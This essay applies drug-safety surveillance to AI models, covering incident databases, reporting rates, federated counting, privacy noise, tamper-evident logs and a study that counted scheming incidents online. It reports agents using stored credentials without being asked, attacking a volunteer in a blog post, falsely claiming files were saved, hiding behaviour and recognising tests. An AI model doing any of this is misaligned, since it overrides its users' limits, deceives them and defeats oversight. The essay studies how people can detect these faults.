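Even with perfect names, calculating the PRR requires other products for comparison, so nobody can calculate it if every hospital in a database runs the same model. If every model has the same fault, such as concealing its actions, the PRR is 1.0 whether that fault accounts for 3% or 30% of the reports on each model. Related drugs can share a side effect too, but a drug database also contains thousands of unrelated drugs. AI models are less varied because developers train them on similar text by similar methods, so shared faults seem quite likely.

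One alternative is to compare a model with its own earlier version. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and users soon complained online that it endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) points out that this fault affected almost everyone and made for entertaining posts, whereas many serious flaws do neither. If hospitals install a new version at different times, those that have it could also be compared with those that don't yet.

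Analysts can also compare groups of users of a single system. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, compare each group's share of the reports with its share of the use. Suppose intensive care accounts for 10% of a model's discharge letters but 30% of the reports about them. The group is then overrepresented by a factor *β* of 3. Its staff may simply report more readily, so the method also needs a limit, *b*, on how far the group's number of reports per true case could exceed the average. Then

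true risk in the group ≥ (*β* / *b*) × average risk

If *b* is 1.5, intensive-care letters are at least twice as likely to be faulty as the average letter. The method corrects for checking the data after every new report. When tested on records of vaccine side effects and mortgage decisions, it identified groups already known to fare worse, using a fraction of the data researchers had originally needed.

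This suits a hospital network that runs one model everywhere, because the hospitals can count letters by ward. But *b* is a matter of judgement, and a fault that affected all wards equally would not show up. Concealment is a problem here too, because if a model misbehaved mainly in settings where nobody was likely to check, those settings would have more faults but possibly fewer reports.

### What the public databases collect

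The large public collections of AI incidents don't allow most of these comparisons. The table uses the definitions quoted by Sidhu and colleagues and the description of collection methods in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026).

| Collection | What it includes | How cases arrive |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated | Volunteers submit mostly news articles, and human editors review them |
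| OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | Events that led to certain harms, or plausibly could have | A news service supplies articles, and language models sort them |
| AIAAIC Repository | Sudden events that become public and cause or could cause harm | Public submissions are one source |

In 2026 the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents. 123 named contributors had sent 84% of its submissions, and most of these contributors did so when they happened to read about an incident. The OECD monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, but it counts many events more than once. It groups articles only if they appear within four days of each other, so a follow-up story a month later can become a new incident. When Mengesha and colleagues searched it for American cases of chatbots encouraging self-harm or failing to discourage it, they found 85 matching entries for 2024 and 2025, but only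 four individual cases after removing duplicates and general stories about the trend.

For a case to enter such a database, somebody must detect the harm, attribute it to AI, record it and disclose it. The report must then reach the database, and the case must fit the database's definition. If each of these six steps lost half the cases, the database would contain one in 64. Cases on classified networks will nearly always go undisclosed, as will most near misses in hospitals. AIAAIC's definition excludes secret cases altogether because it requires the event to become public. Similarly, when Gomez and colleagues applied their own rules to a military targeting case, they discarded it at the second step of those rules, which preserve existing legal exemptions.

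Most entries also concern a newsworthy event rather than one model's behaviour. Dai, Raji and colleagues cite an entry about New Orleans police using facial recognition software that the city had banned. The entry describes what the police did, but it can't help anyone calculate how often the software fails. The researchers argue that pooled reports can reveal how a system behaves only if they are all about that one identified system. In one of their examples, a hospital network collects an AI note-taking tool's drafts, clinicians' edits and their comments on the tool, and learns that it tends to make mistakes with medicines that patients must take on a schedule. The researchers knew of no public scheme of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

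Self-driving cars provide a rare test of how much the news misses, because California requires companies to report every collision during testing. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these reports with the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The database never had more than four incidents in a month, while the companies reported up to 22 collisions. The monthly counts were barely correlated (0.12). The database had no incidents in 54% of the months, although the companies reported at least one collision every month. Many of these collisions were presumably too minor to make the news. But the news probably covers misbehaviour on private servers far less well, because the collisions happened on public roads in front of witnesses.

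### Separating harm from use

The number of incidents can rise because models behave worse, people use them more, or people report more. Mengesha and colleagues try to separate the first two causes by first asking how many risk events occur in a given period among a given group of subjects with a given opportunity for harm. For example, a hospital network might ask how many times per quarter its model omits a warning from a letter it drafts for a patient on a dangerous combination of drugs. Analysts then estimate the trends in use and in harm per use, and assign one of four labels based on the two trends.

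| | Harm per use is rising | Harm per use is falling |
|---|---|---|
| Use is growing | Escalating | Mitigating |
| Use is shrinking | Concentrating | Receding |

If the evidence is too weak to tell, the label is "unclassifiable".

In their main example, Mengesha and colleagues estimated how often Americans discussed suicide or self-harm with a chatbot that encouraged it or failed to discourage it. Such conversations rose from about 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. But the total number of conversations in which users sought support on these subjects rose from 4 million to 12 million, so the harmful share fell from 60% to about a third. The label is therefore "mitigating", with a probability of 59%. "Unclassifiable" has a probability of 32% and "escalating" 10%.

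The example shows why raw counts mislead, but it is weaker than it looks because the number of harmful conversations was estimated, not counted. Mengesha and colleagues multiplied an estimate of all relevant conversations by the share of bad responses that OpenAI had reported for its own models, and assumed that other companies' chatbots were similar. The improvement per conversation therefore comes largely from OpenAI's own tests. Even this kind of estimate would be difficult for a deployment that the developer can't observe, since outsiders know neither how much people use the model nor how often it fails.

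Abraham and colleagues borrow from epidemiology to sort each type of incident into one of six phases: no evidenced occurrence, rare occurrence, rapid expansion, endemic and unmitigated, endemic and mitigated, and rare and mitigated. Each phase calls for a different response, such as closer monitoring for a rare problem or mandatory reporting for one that is spreading. They stress that the first phase means "absence of evidence", a sensible warning for anyone responsible for an unobserved deployment.

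Their statistical model did badly at assigning these phases. For self-driving cars, the phases it derived from the AI Incident Database matched those from California's collision reports in only 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts should assign the phases, using the statistics as one input. Expert judgement helped with self-driving cars because anyone could find out which companies were operating and where. On a classified network, only experts with clearances would have that information.

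Both proposals depend on a reasonable measure of use. California publishes how many miles self-driving cars travel, but for deepfakes Abraham and colleagues had to rely on how many people had bookmarked eight programs on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

### Scheming in the wild

*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) is the most direct attempt to count misaligned behaviour in ordinary use. Instead of using news reports, it searched the social network X for posts in which people shared evidence of an AI system misbehaving. The researchers work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and the UK AI Security Institute funded the project. The paper defines scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, but it also counts "scheming-related" behaviour, which may be only misaligned or only covert, so an agent that openly deletes files against instructions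 can count.

The researchers collected posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI and either misbehaviour or a reaction such as shock. Each post also had to include an image or a link to a shared conversation. A cheap language model removed clearly irrelevant posts. A stronger one, Claude Opus 4.6, read the rest, including any screenshots, and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. A score of 5 required clear evidence of behaviour more likely to be explained by scheming or something related than by an ordinary error. Finally, the researchers merged posts about the same event and removed experiments.

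| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Posts collected | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that passed the first screening | 183,420 |
| Posts that scored 5 or more | 895 |
| Separate incidents | 698 |

Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7, one scored 8 and none scored 9. In the incident that scored 8, an agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used software library, and a volunteer rejected it. The agent then wrote and published a blog post attacking the volunteer by name. Its owner later released the system prompt, which contained no instruction to do anything like this. Without the prompt, nobody could have ruled out that the owner had told the agent to do it.

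Another incident resembles the one with the borrowed password. A coding agent that was supposed to create a demonstration account used stored credentials, unasked, to write a paid subscription directly into the live database. In a third incident, Claude Opus 4.6 twice assured a user that it had saved some files when it hadn't, and the data were lost.

To check the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts. Their agreement with each other was 0.70, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Claude Opus 4.6's agreement with their combined scores was 0.77. This is reassuring about borderline posts, but the researchers had picked the 52 to include many clear examples, while almost all of the 183,420 posts contained nothing of interest. If the model wrongly passed only one in 1,000 of those irrelevant posts, about 180 of the 895 would be mistakes. Some of the incidents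 it scored also involved its own developer's models, including at least one that involved Claude Opus 4.6 itself.

The result that attracted the most attention was the increase in incidents over time. The researchers found 65 in the first month and 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold rise that is far too large to be due to chance. A general increase in complaints doesn't explain it either, because over the same period posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold and negative posts about AI rose 1.3-fold.

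The increase doesn't mean that models became almost five times as likely to misbehave. Several new agents came out during those months, including OpenClaw, a free program that lets a language model operate a user's computer and accounts. If people had given agents five times as much work, the same rate of misbehaviour per task would have produced the whole increase. People may also have become better at documenting what they saw. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge all this, and say that measuring a model's tendency to scheme would require knowing how many times it could have schemed but didn't.

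Later figures from the same project are harder to interpret. Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026) gives 158 incidents for June, 306 for July and 1,664 for the year so far. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) called July a record, but the project's paper had counted 319 incidents in the 32 days to 12 March. Either that peak was split between two calendar months or the project now counts differently. If the figures are comparable, the count roughly halved between March and June and then doubled, which looks more like changes in what people post than steady growth in misbehaviour.

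The project also misses behaviour that users can't see or can't share. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found no clear case of a model giving reasons that differed from its real ones, and suggest that such cases may be too subtle for users to notice. They expect healthcare and government to be underrepresented on X. Software developers posted most of the cases recorded in 2026, according to Eastern Eye (2026).

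The 698 incidents are still valuable for deployments that outsiders can't observe. Only a small fraction of them were in the AI Incident Database. They show that models misbehave in ordinary work, and they give hospitals and military commands a list of behaviours to look for. But they don't provide a rate that a hospital could apply to its own model.

### How long the third report takes

Even without a measured rate of misbehaviour, it is useful to calculate how fast a reporting system would react to an assumed one. Suppose 200 hospitals run the same model, each with 1,000 interactions a day, and the model misbehaves in one interaction out of 100,000. Staff notice 10% of these events and report 6% of those they notice. The usual rules for ratios require at least three reports, so the table shows the average wait for the third report, and how that wait changes if staff report 50% of the events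 they notice.

| | 6% of noticed events reported | 50% of noticed events reported |
|---|---|---|
| Events a day | 2 | 2 |
| Events noticed a day | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Reports a day | 0.012 | 0.1 |
| Average wait for the third report | 250 days | 30 days |
| Events by then | 500 | 60 |

These inputs are illustrative. The 6% comes from Hazell and Shakir's review of drug reactions, where it already allows for reactions that nobody noticed, so applying it only to noticed events is pessimistic. If 6% of all events led to a report, the third report would arrive after 25 days on average.

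The wait for the third report also varies a lot by chance. It averages 250 days, but if events occur independently, it would be between 68 and 525 days nine times out of ten, and more than a year almost one time in five.

Adding hospitals brings the warning sooner but doesn't reduce the number of events before it. With 400 hospitals, the third report would come after 125 days instead of 250, but there would be four events a day, so the total would still be 500. The total would fall only if hospitals noticed or reported a larger share of events.

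The calculation also assumes that somebody recognises that the three reports describe the same problem. Suppose hospitals use two names for the model and two categories for the behaviour, so that reports fall evenly under four labels. The average wait until one of the labels has three reports would then be about 490 days, nearly twice as long, and almost 1,000 events would have occurred. Agreeing on labels could therefore save about as much time as doubling the share of events that staff report.

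### What no reports can prove

The same reasoning shows how much comfort a hospital network can take from hearing nothing. Let *q* be the chance that any one event leads to a report, which is 0.10 × 0.06 = 0.006 in the example. If *n* events occur, the chance that none is reported is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*q*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So if there have been no reports, it is possible to say with 95% confidence only that there were fewer than about 3/*q* events. Here that is 500. (It matches the 500 events in the table only because the rule there happened to require three reports.)

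How reassuring this is depends on how much people used the model. In a month, the 200 hospitals would have 6 million interactions, and 500 events among them would be a rate of one in 12,000, so a silent month is compatible with a rate eight times the one in the example. After a silent year, with 73 million interactions, the upper limit on the rate falls to about one in 146,000.

The limit also depends heavily on *q*. In every row of the table except the first, the share of noticed events that staff report is fixed at 6%.

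| Share of events noticed | Share of those reported | *q* | Events compatible with no reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 0.05 | Up to 60 |
| 10% | 6% | 0.006 | Up to 500 |
| 2% | 6% | 0.0012 | Up to 2,500 |
| 0.1% | 6% | 0.00006 | Up to 50,000 |
| 0% | 6% | 0 | No limit |

A model that conceals its behaviour belongs near the bottom of the table. Its *q* could be almost zero, so a lack of reports puts practically no limit on the number of events. A hospital can't solve this problem by planting faults to measure *q*, since staff may notice planted faults more easily than concealed ones. It can't use an average *q* either. If staff reported 1.2% of visible events and no concealed ones, and the two kinds were equally common, the average *q* would be 0.006. But a year without reports would limit only the number of visible events, to about 250, while the number of concealed events could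 be any size.

For the same reason, the positive feedback Anthropic reported from its government customers gives no upper bound on how often Claude misbehaved unless somebody measures *q* on their networks.

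## Collecting counts and test results without removing the data

An absence of reports is weak evidence when nobody knows what share of events people report. Investigators could avoid this problem by searching every site's records themselves, but hospitals are reluctant to hand over patients' files, and a military command can't hand over classified ones. Investigators can instead send the question to each site and collect only the answer, leaving the records where they are. The FDA has monitored drugs this way at full scale since 2016, through a network called the Sentinel System.

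### How Sentinel gets answers without the records

The records belong to insurers and other health care organisations, known as data partners. The agency has no direct access to them, as FDA's *Update on Facilitation of Public and Sponsor Access* explains. A study goes through these steps:

1. Each partner converts its records into a shared layout, the Sentinel Common Data Model, so that a prescription or a hospital stay looks the same everywhere.
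2. The partner runs a program that checks the converted data for errors and oddities.
3. FDA scientists design a study, and the Sentinel Operations Center, which runs the network, writes it as a program and sends it to the partners.
4. Each partner runs the program behind its own firewall.
5. The partners return summary results without identifying details, and the centre combines them.

The error check covers more than 900 parameters, according to Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System (2022 to 2024)* (2025). Preparing the data is probably the hardest part, but partners can then use the data to answer many different questions.

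In October 2025 the Sentinel Initiative counted 138.7 million people in its network whose records were still growing, and 1.5 billion person-years of data. It also listed 541.5 million patient identifiers. That is more than the population of the United States because a person who changes insurer can get a new identifier.

A single published case described an infant whose blood sugar fell dangerously low while taking nadolol, a beta-blocker, for a growth of blood vessels. The case led the FDA to use Sentinel to find out how often doctors gave beta-blockers to children and how often low blood sugar followed. The FDA combined the results with spontaneous reports, other published cases and poison-centre data, then added a warning to the labels of all beta-blockers.

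Counts can also dispel a suspicion. In 2019 a registry of pregnant women who had taken modafinil or armodafinil, two drugs for excessive sleepiness, suggested that their babies had more heart defects than usual. The registry was small, so the FDA ran two analyses in Sentinel and found no link. Between 2022 and 2024, Sentinel studies contributed to four label changes and one product withdrawal, while 17 studies led the FDA to decide that no action was needed.

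But the FDA can use Sentinel only for questions that its records cover. Most of its data are insurance claims, which lack clinical detail, and over the same three years the FDA judged Sentinel's main analysis system unable to study 134 safety concerns. Counts may also need explaining, so when an alert looks serious, FDA staff can ask for the medical histories of the patients involved, without names. A similar network for AI would need some way to trace a worrying count back to the prompts that produced it.

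### Registries for devices and for AI

A registry records every patient who gets a certain device or treatment. It includes the successes as well as the failures, so researchers can use it to calculate a failure rate. By 2007 Australia's joint replacement registry had found that surgeons were replacing one artificial hip, DePuy's ASR, unusually often. DePuy withdrew the hip in Australia in 2009 and worldwide in 2010.

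In November 2024 the American College of Radiology launched Assess-AI, a registry that tracks AI programs that look for problems such as bleeding in the brain or blood clots in the lungs. Hospitals send in the AI's results, the radiologists' reports and data about the scans, with identifying details removed, according to AHRA, an association of imaging managers. Unlike Sentinel's records, these are therefore sent outside the hospital.

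The registry tracks the scanner, the imaging protocol and the software version, and measures how often the AI agrees with the radiologist's report. A drop in agreement after a hospital installs a new scanner would be worth investigating. High agreement is harder to interpret, because radiologists sometimes accept an AI system's mistakes, as they did in the mammogram experiment. A discharge letter has no independent second reading to compare with, and the nearest equivalent is the version the doctor signs after editing the model's draft.

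The American College of Radiology's *Assess AI Report User Guide* describes a national dashboard that combines data from all vendors, so the average could hide a fault in one company's product. Hospitals can also compare their results with sites that use the same or similar products, which should work better as more sites join. When Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* was published, only four health systems were fully connected, with dozens more on the way.

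On 3 December 2026 ECRI (2026), a non-profit that works on health care safety, announced a broader project, an FDA contract to monitor how AI-enabled devices perform in real use. Its chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, had said in November that ECRI was looking for hospitals to help build the monitoring framework, but gave no timetable or budget (Health Data Management, *ECRI says it will work with the FDA*, 2026). *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026), a doctor's blog post, adds that ECRI will recruit hospitals until March 2027, analyse 12 months of data and publish dashboards. None of these accounts explains whether the records will stay in the hospitals. The contract covers medical devices, so a tool that only drafts letters may fall outside it.

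### The same steps for a hospital's model

Sentinel's steps would work for a model's logs as well as for insurance claims. The hospitals would need a common log format that includes the checksum of the weights, the system prompt, each tool the model called, the model's output and the version a doctor finally signed. No such standard seems to be in general use, and Rao and colleagues list logging across distributed systems among the unsolved problems of monitoring.

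The developer or an independent body would then write a monitor and send it to every hospital. Engineers there could read the code and try it on invented letters before running it on real ones. At the end of the month, the monitor would search the log, a pharmacist would judge the alarms, and the hospital would send back a small table. The made-up figures below are for a hospital that produces 60,000 letters a month and is halfway through replacing one version of its model with another.

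| Model version | Behaviour | Letters checked | Alarms | Confirmed by a pharmacist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Missing drug warning | 41,000 | 44 | 3 |
| New | Missing drug warning | 19,000 | 31 | 12 |

The confirmed rate is about 7 per 100,000 letters for the old version and 63 for the new one, almost nine times as high. Counting alarms alone would make the new version look only one and a half times as bad, because most alarms are false and false alarms are equally common with both versions. The pharmacist's judgement is therefore worth the time it takes. The hospital would still have to check that the two versions were writing letters for similar patients.

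A monitor for free text could consist of language models. Pennic (2026), in *FDA Awards Cognita Imaging $1.29M to Validate LLM-as-a-Jury Evaluation*, reports that the FDA is paying a company to develop a "jury" of models that evaluates AI-written radiology reports, using a million exams. That is a large test for common errors, but it would contain only about ten examples of a fault that occurred in one report in 100,000.

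Regular counts make an absence of findings much more informative. The 200 hospitals in the earlier example have 6 million interactions a month. If staff reported 0.6% of events, a month without reports was compatible with up to 500 events. If a monitor checked every interaction and caught half of the events, a month without a confirmed case would be compatible with up to about six, or one in a million interactions. The lower figure applies only to behaviour that the monitor catches half the time, and nobody knows what share of concealed behaviour it would catch.

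### A few fully logged sites

Not every hospital has to take part. Health agencies track influenza through weekly reports from a sample of clinics, known as sentinel sites, and assume the rest of the country is similar. (The FDA's Sentinel System shares the name but works differently.) For AI, a few hospitals could log everything, run several monitors and pay specialists to read a sample of the outputs.

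Even a few such sites could detect a problem sooner than spontaneous reporting from every site. In the earlier example, the third report from 200 hospitals arrived after 250 days on average, when about 500 events had occurred. Suppose instead that five of the hospitals were fully logged and their reviewers caught half of the events there. Those five would have one event every 20 days and catch one every 40, so they would catch the third after 120 days on average. About 240 events would have occurred across the network by then.

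The main weakness is that the five hospitals may not be typical. Volunteers are likely to be large teaching hospitals with good IT departments, and a fault that depends on one small hospital's fine-tuning or system prompt would never appear in their logs. Choosing the sites at random and changing them every year would help, though a hospital that didn't volunteer might do the work badly. The model's input must also not reveal that a site is fully logged. If the system prompt mentioned the extra monitoring, the results might show only how the model behaves when it is told about monitoring.

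### Sending every site the same test

Medical laboratories use a simpler method of comparison called proficiency testing. An outside body sends the same samples to many laboratories, which analyse them and return their results. American law requires this for many of the more complex tests on patients' samples, typically with five samples three times a year for each kind of test. A laboratory that keeps failing can lose permission to perform that kind of test. Laboratories that do only simple tests are exempt.

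Every site could run the same 500 invented cases through its own copy of the AI model and return the scores, without using any patient data. If most hospitals' models omitted a warning in about 10 of the 500 letters and one hospital's omitted it in 75, somebody should find out what that hospital had changed. The test would also suit classified networks, because it is much easier to bring unclassified prompts into such a network than to get classified prompts out.

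A shared test is good at finding a site that differs from the others but bad at finding rare misbehaviour. If a fault appears once in 100,000 outputs, a site that runs 500 cases has about a 0.5% chance of seeing it. Running the same cases at 200 sites produces 100,000 outputs, which raises the chance to 63% if the fault occurs at random. But if a rare kind of prompt triggers the fault and the 500 cases don't include that kind, running them at more sites won't reveal it.

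Laboratories are also tempted to take more care with samples they know are tests, so American rules require them to handle test samples exactly like patients' samples. In 1985 the CDC reported that it had sent 13 drug-testing laboratories prepared urine samples disguised as patients' samples. Some of the laboratories missed most or all of the samples containing certain drugs, and the CDC concluded that they took greater care when they knew they were being tested. A model that recognises a test poses the same problem, so hospitals would have to mix the invented cases into the ordinary queue, with realistic names and dates, and intercept the letters before they went out. The cases would also have to change regularly, since a developer might train a later model on them, deliberately or not.

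### Adding up counts that nobody can read

A hospital may not want anyone to know that its model produced 12 dangerous letters, especially if a competitor's produced none. Secure aggregation lets a group of hospitals reveal their total without revealing any single count. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its count and the other subtracts from its own.

| Hospital | True count | Secret numbers | What it sends |
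|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | +61 (shared with B), +17 (shared with C) | 80 |
| B | 0 | −61 (shared with A), +40 (shared with C) | −21 |
| C | 5 | −17 (shared with A), −40 (shared with B) | −52 |
| Total | 7 | 0 | 7 |

Real systems use much larger random numbers, so what each hospital sends looks random. If one hospital drops out halfway, its secret numbers no longer cancel. Practical versions solve this by giving the other hospitals pieces of its key. The method needs little computation even for 200 hospitals, which form 19,900 pairs.

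The method can't detect false counts, such as a hospital sending 0 instead of 12. The total also leaks information if the group is too small. With only two members, each could subtract its own count from the total and learn the other's. A bigger drawback for safety work is that investigators can't tell where the events happened. If 190 hospitals have no events and one has 12 because of its own fine-tuning, the total looks like a mild problem everywhere. Google has used secure aggregation to train text prediction for its phone keyboard, but there seems to be no public example of its use to count a model's misbehaviour.

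### Noise that protects one patient

Even a true total can identify someone. If a small clinic's count rises from 0 to 1 in the month when a well-known patient stayed there, people may guess whose letter was wrong. Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to the count before anyone outside sees it. The noise *x* usually comes from the Laplace distribution, which has the density

*p*(*x*) = (*ε* / 2Δ) × e^(−*ε*|*x*| / Δ)

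Here Δ is the most that one record can change the count, so Δ is 1 when a hospital counts letters. The number *ε* sets the strength of the protection. Adding or removing one record changes the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^*ε*, so a smaller *ε* means more privacy and more noise. The noise has a standard deviation of √2 × Δ / *ε*.

Suppose a hospital uses an *ε* of 0.5, which gives a standard deviation of 2.8, and investigators call whenever its published monthly count is 3 or more.

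| True events in the month | Chance that investigators call |
|---|---|
| 0 | 11% |
| 1 | 18% |
| 2 | 30% |
| 5 | 82% |
| 10 | 98% |

With 60,000 letters a month and one bad letter in 100,000, the true count will nearly always be 0, 1 or 2. With noise added to counts this small, investigators would miss most of the months with a real event and often call when there had been none. Better statistics can't fix this, because the noise is designed to hide the effect of adding or removing one record, and at a single site the rare event is one record.

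Pooling helps if the hospitals share the noise between them instead of each adding the full amount. The 200 hospitals should have about 60 events a month in total. If each added the full amount of noise, the noise in the total would have a standard deviation of 40, and 60 events would barely stand out. If each added only a small share and they combined their counts by secure aggregation, the total would need only as much noise as one hospital would add by itself. The standard deviation would then be 2.8, and the 60 events would be obvious.

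Differential privacy takes very little computation, but it makes results less accurate, and the privacy guarantee weakens with repeated use. If a patient gets a letter every month, the values of *ε* add up to 6 over a year, and e⁶ is about 400, which is a weak guarantee. Apple uses the technique to learn what people commonly ask its AI image generator to draw. It suits this purpose because popular requests can still be detected through the noise. Unusual requests can't, and those looking for misaligned behaviour need to find the unusual cases.

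### Detecting altered logs and swapped models

Counts are only as good as the logs behind them, and a hospital facing a lawsuit might be tempted to edit its logs. A hash chain makes later edits detectable. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, like the checksum of a model's weights. The fingerprint for each new log entry is calculated from the entry and the previous fingerprint together:

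*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, entry *n*)

Changing entry 500 changes its fingerprint and every later one. The hospital could still rewrite the whole chain, so it has to give the latest fingerprint to an outsider, perhaps once a day. A typical fingerprint is 64 characters, short enough to read over the phone from an air-gapped network.

If the chain still matches the deposited fingerprint, nobody has altered or removed the entries that came before it. A match doesn't prove that the entries were accurate or complete, because software that never recorded the borrowed password would still produce a valid chain. The fingerprints reveal almost nothing about the entries, provided the hospital adds a random number to each one so that nobody can confirm a guess about a short entry. The hospital mainly needs storage and the discipline to keep making the deposits. Web browsers already use public logs built on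 a related principle to catch fraudulent security certificates. The EU's AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months, but it doesn't require this kind of protection.

Hardware attestation can show which model was running. Some processors contain a secret key from the manufacturer. When the machine starts, the processor calculates fingerprints of the software it loads and signs them with this key. That software can then add a fingerprint of the model's weights. A developer can check the signature with the manufacturer's public key and confirm that the hospital ran the version named in its monthly table. The same method can show that nobody had tampered with the monitor.

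Attestation reveals which model and hardware a site uses, and a full set of signatures would reveal how many machines it has. Attestation proves what one machine loaded but can't rule out a second, undisclosed machine. It also offers weaker protection when the suspect owns the hardware, because the owner has the physical access needed to extract the signing keys. In 2025 a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University extracted such keys from recent server chips by attaching inexpensive equipment to the memory.

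Unlike the other methods, attestation already has a prominent use in AI. Apple's devices send requests to its cloud models only if the server proves that it is running software Apple has published for inspection. Apple's use protects users from the company running the server, whereas a developer would want protection from a careless or dishonest deployer. Attestation requires recent hardware, which many hospitals don't have.

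### One-way transfer out of classified networks

Exporting even a short table from a classified network requires a safe method. A data diode physically restricts data to one direction, typically with a light source at one end of a fibre and a sensor at the other. Militaries often use diodes to bring data into secret networks without letting any out. A diode installed in the opposite direction lets a command export its monthly counts without giving outsiders a path in.

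The diode makes data travel in only one direction but doesn't restrict its content, so a filter and usually a human reviewer have to check what goes through. A fixed format makes this easier, but even a table of 30 counts, each between 0 and 999, can carry about 300 bits, enough for a tampered monitor to smuggle out several map coordinates. Replacing the exact numbers with four bands, such as "1 to 9", cuts this to 60 bits, still enough for one location. Reviewers can't spot a hidden message by looking at the numbers, so they would have to trust the monitor's software or recalculate the counts separately.

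Approved transfer systems are expensive and need trained staff, but many classified networks already have them for other purposes. No public document seems to describe a military command using one to export counts of a model's misbehaviour to its developer.

### Counts can reveal what a military is doing

The number of alarms may be less sensitive than the number of interactions. If a command's use of a model triples in one month, a spy who sees the figure will suspect that an operation is coming. Combined data have revealed military locations before. In January 2018, analysts noticed that a map of exercise routes, which the fitness company Strava had published without names, showed the outlines of military bases in Syria and Afghanistan because soldiers had jogged around them.

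Differential privacy normally hides one record, but a military operation may involve thousands, so the counts could still reveal it. Hiding 10,000 prompts with an *ε* of 0.5 would require noise with a standard deviation of about 28,000, which would make any count of misbehaviour useless. Secure aggregation across many commands would hide which command was busy, but not that the military as a whole was busy.

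A command could instead run the sequential test on its own network and tell the developer nothing until the number of confirmed cases crossed a threshold. It would then need to send only the model version and the type of behaviour. This message would reveal a weakness in the model but not how much anyone used it, and delaying it by a few months would make its timing less useful to a spy. Commands that won't accept even this could give exact counts to a cleared intermediary.

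### Who would do the work

Unlike many hospitals, Sentinel's data partners are large organisations with staff who understand data. In its *AHA Letter to FDA on AI enabled Medical Devices* (2025), the American Hospital Association responded on behalf of nearly 5,000 hospitals and other health care organisations to the FDA's questions about measuring AI devices in real use. 24x7 reports that the association asked the FDA to concentrate on higher-risk devices and to deal with shortages of infrastructure and resources, particularly at rural hospitals and those that serve many poor patients. Rao and colleagues likewise found that organisations struggle to hire people who can monitor AI.

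The slow start of Assess-AI suggests that the difficulty is real, even though an association of hospitals has an interest in avoiding new duties. Reviewing alarms may be the smaller part of the work, since sixty false alarms a month, at five minutes each, would take a pharmacist five hours. A hospital also needs an engineer to convert logs into a common format and repair the conversion after every software update, and a small hospital may not have one. Most American hospitals buy their electronic record systems from a few companies, so those companies could build the format once for all their customers. That would cover drafts written inside the record system but not a model that a hospital had downloaded and set up itself.

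### A monitor finds what somebody thought to look for

Any list of behaviours to count leaves out those nobody has imagined. Sentinel partly addresses this with TreeScan, a program that searches thousands of diagnoses for any that become more common after people start taking a drug. In early results for semaglutide, the diabetes and weight-loss drug, it flagged nausea and other known effects. By the end of 2024, only two alerts from such searches had led the FDA to open an investigation, and it closed both at a preliminary stage. TreeScan also relies on the diagnoses doctors record, so it can link a drug to a known disease unexpectedly but can't detect a disease that doctors don't yet recognise.

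The closest equivalent for AI is Clio, which Anthropic built to study how people use Claude. As Dai, Raji and colleagues describe it, Clio groups similar conversations into clusters and has Claude label each cluster afterwards, to find patterns nobody anticipated. A hospital could run something similar on its own server and return the labels with their counts. But a label is free text and may reveal more than a number does. A cluster also needs many similar conversations, so a fault that appeared twice in a month would probably end up inside a large, ordinary cluster such as "discharge letters". A model that labels its own conversations might also misdescribe the ones that show misaligned behaviour.

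A person can still notice and report a fault that was not on any list, and good logs make such a report more valuable. Once a nurse has described a new kind of fault, every site can search its stored logs and count earlier cases that nobody noticed at the time.

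## Confirming a report and correcting offline copies

When a nurse or an analyst reports that a model misbehaved, someone has to find out whether the model caused the problem. Drug regulators do the same for each suspected side effect, but they can rarely be sure that a drug caused it in a single patient. AI investigators can sometimes be much more certain, because they can run the model again.

### How drug safety judges one case

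Suppose a patient gets a rash five days after starting an antibiotic. An assessor checks whether the timing fits, whether a virus or another drug could explain the rash, whether the rash faded when the patient stopped the antibiotic, and whether it came back when the patient took the antibiotic again. The rash coming back is the most persuasive evidence, but doctors seldom restart the antibiotic to test for this because another dose could be dangerous.

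The Naranjo score, published in 1981, turns these considerations into points.

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Did the reaction start after the patient took the drug? | +2 | −1 |
| Could something else have caused it? | −1 | +2 |
| Did it return when the patient took the drug again? | +2 | −1 |
| Did it return when the patient took a placebo? | −1 | +1 |
| Did it improve when the patient stopped the drug? | +1 | 0 |
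| Each of five other questions, such as whether a higher dose made it worse | +1 | 0 |

An unknown answer scores 0. A total of 9 or more makes the drug a "definite" cause, 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and anything lower "doubtful". The score is 6 if the rash started after the first dose, had no other likely cause, faded when the patient stopped taking the antibiotic, and is a known side effect of it. Without a second exposure, a case counts as definite only if almost every other answer points to the drug.

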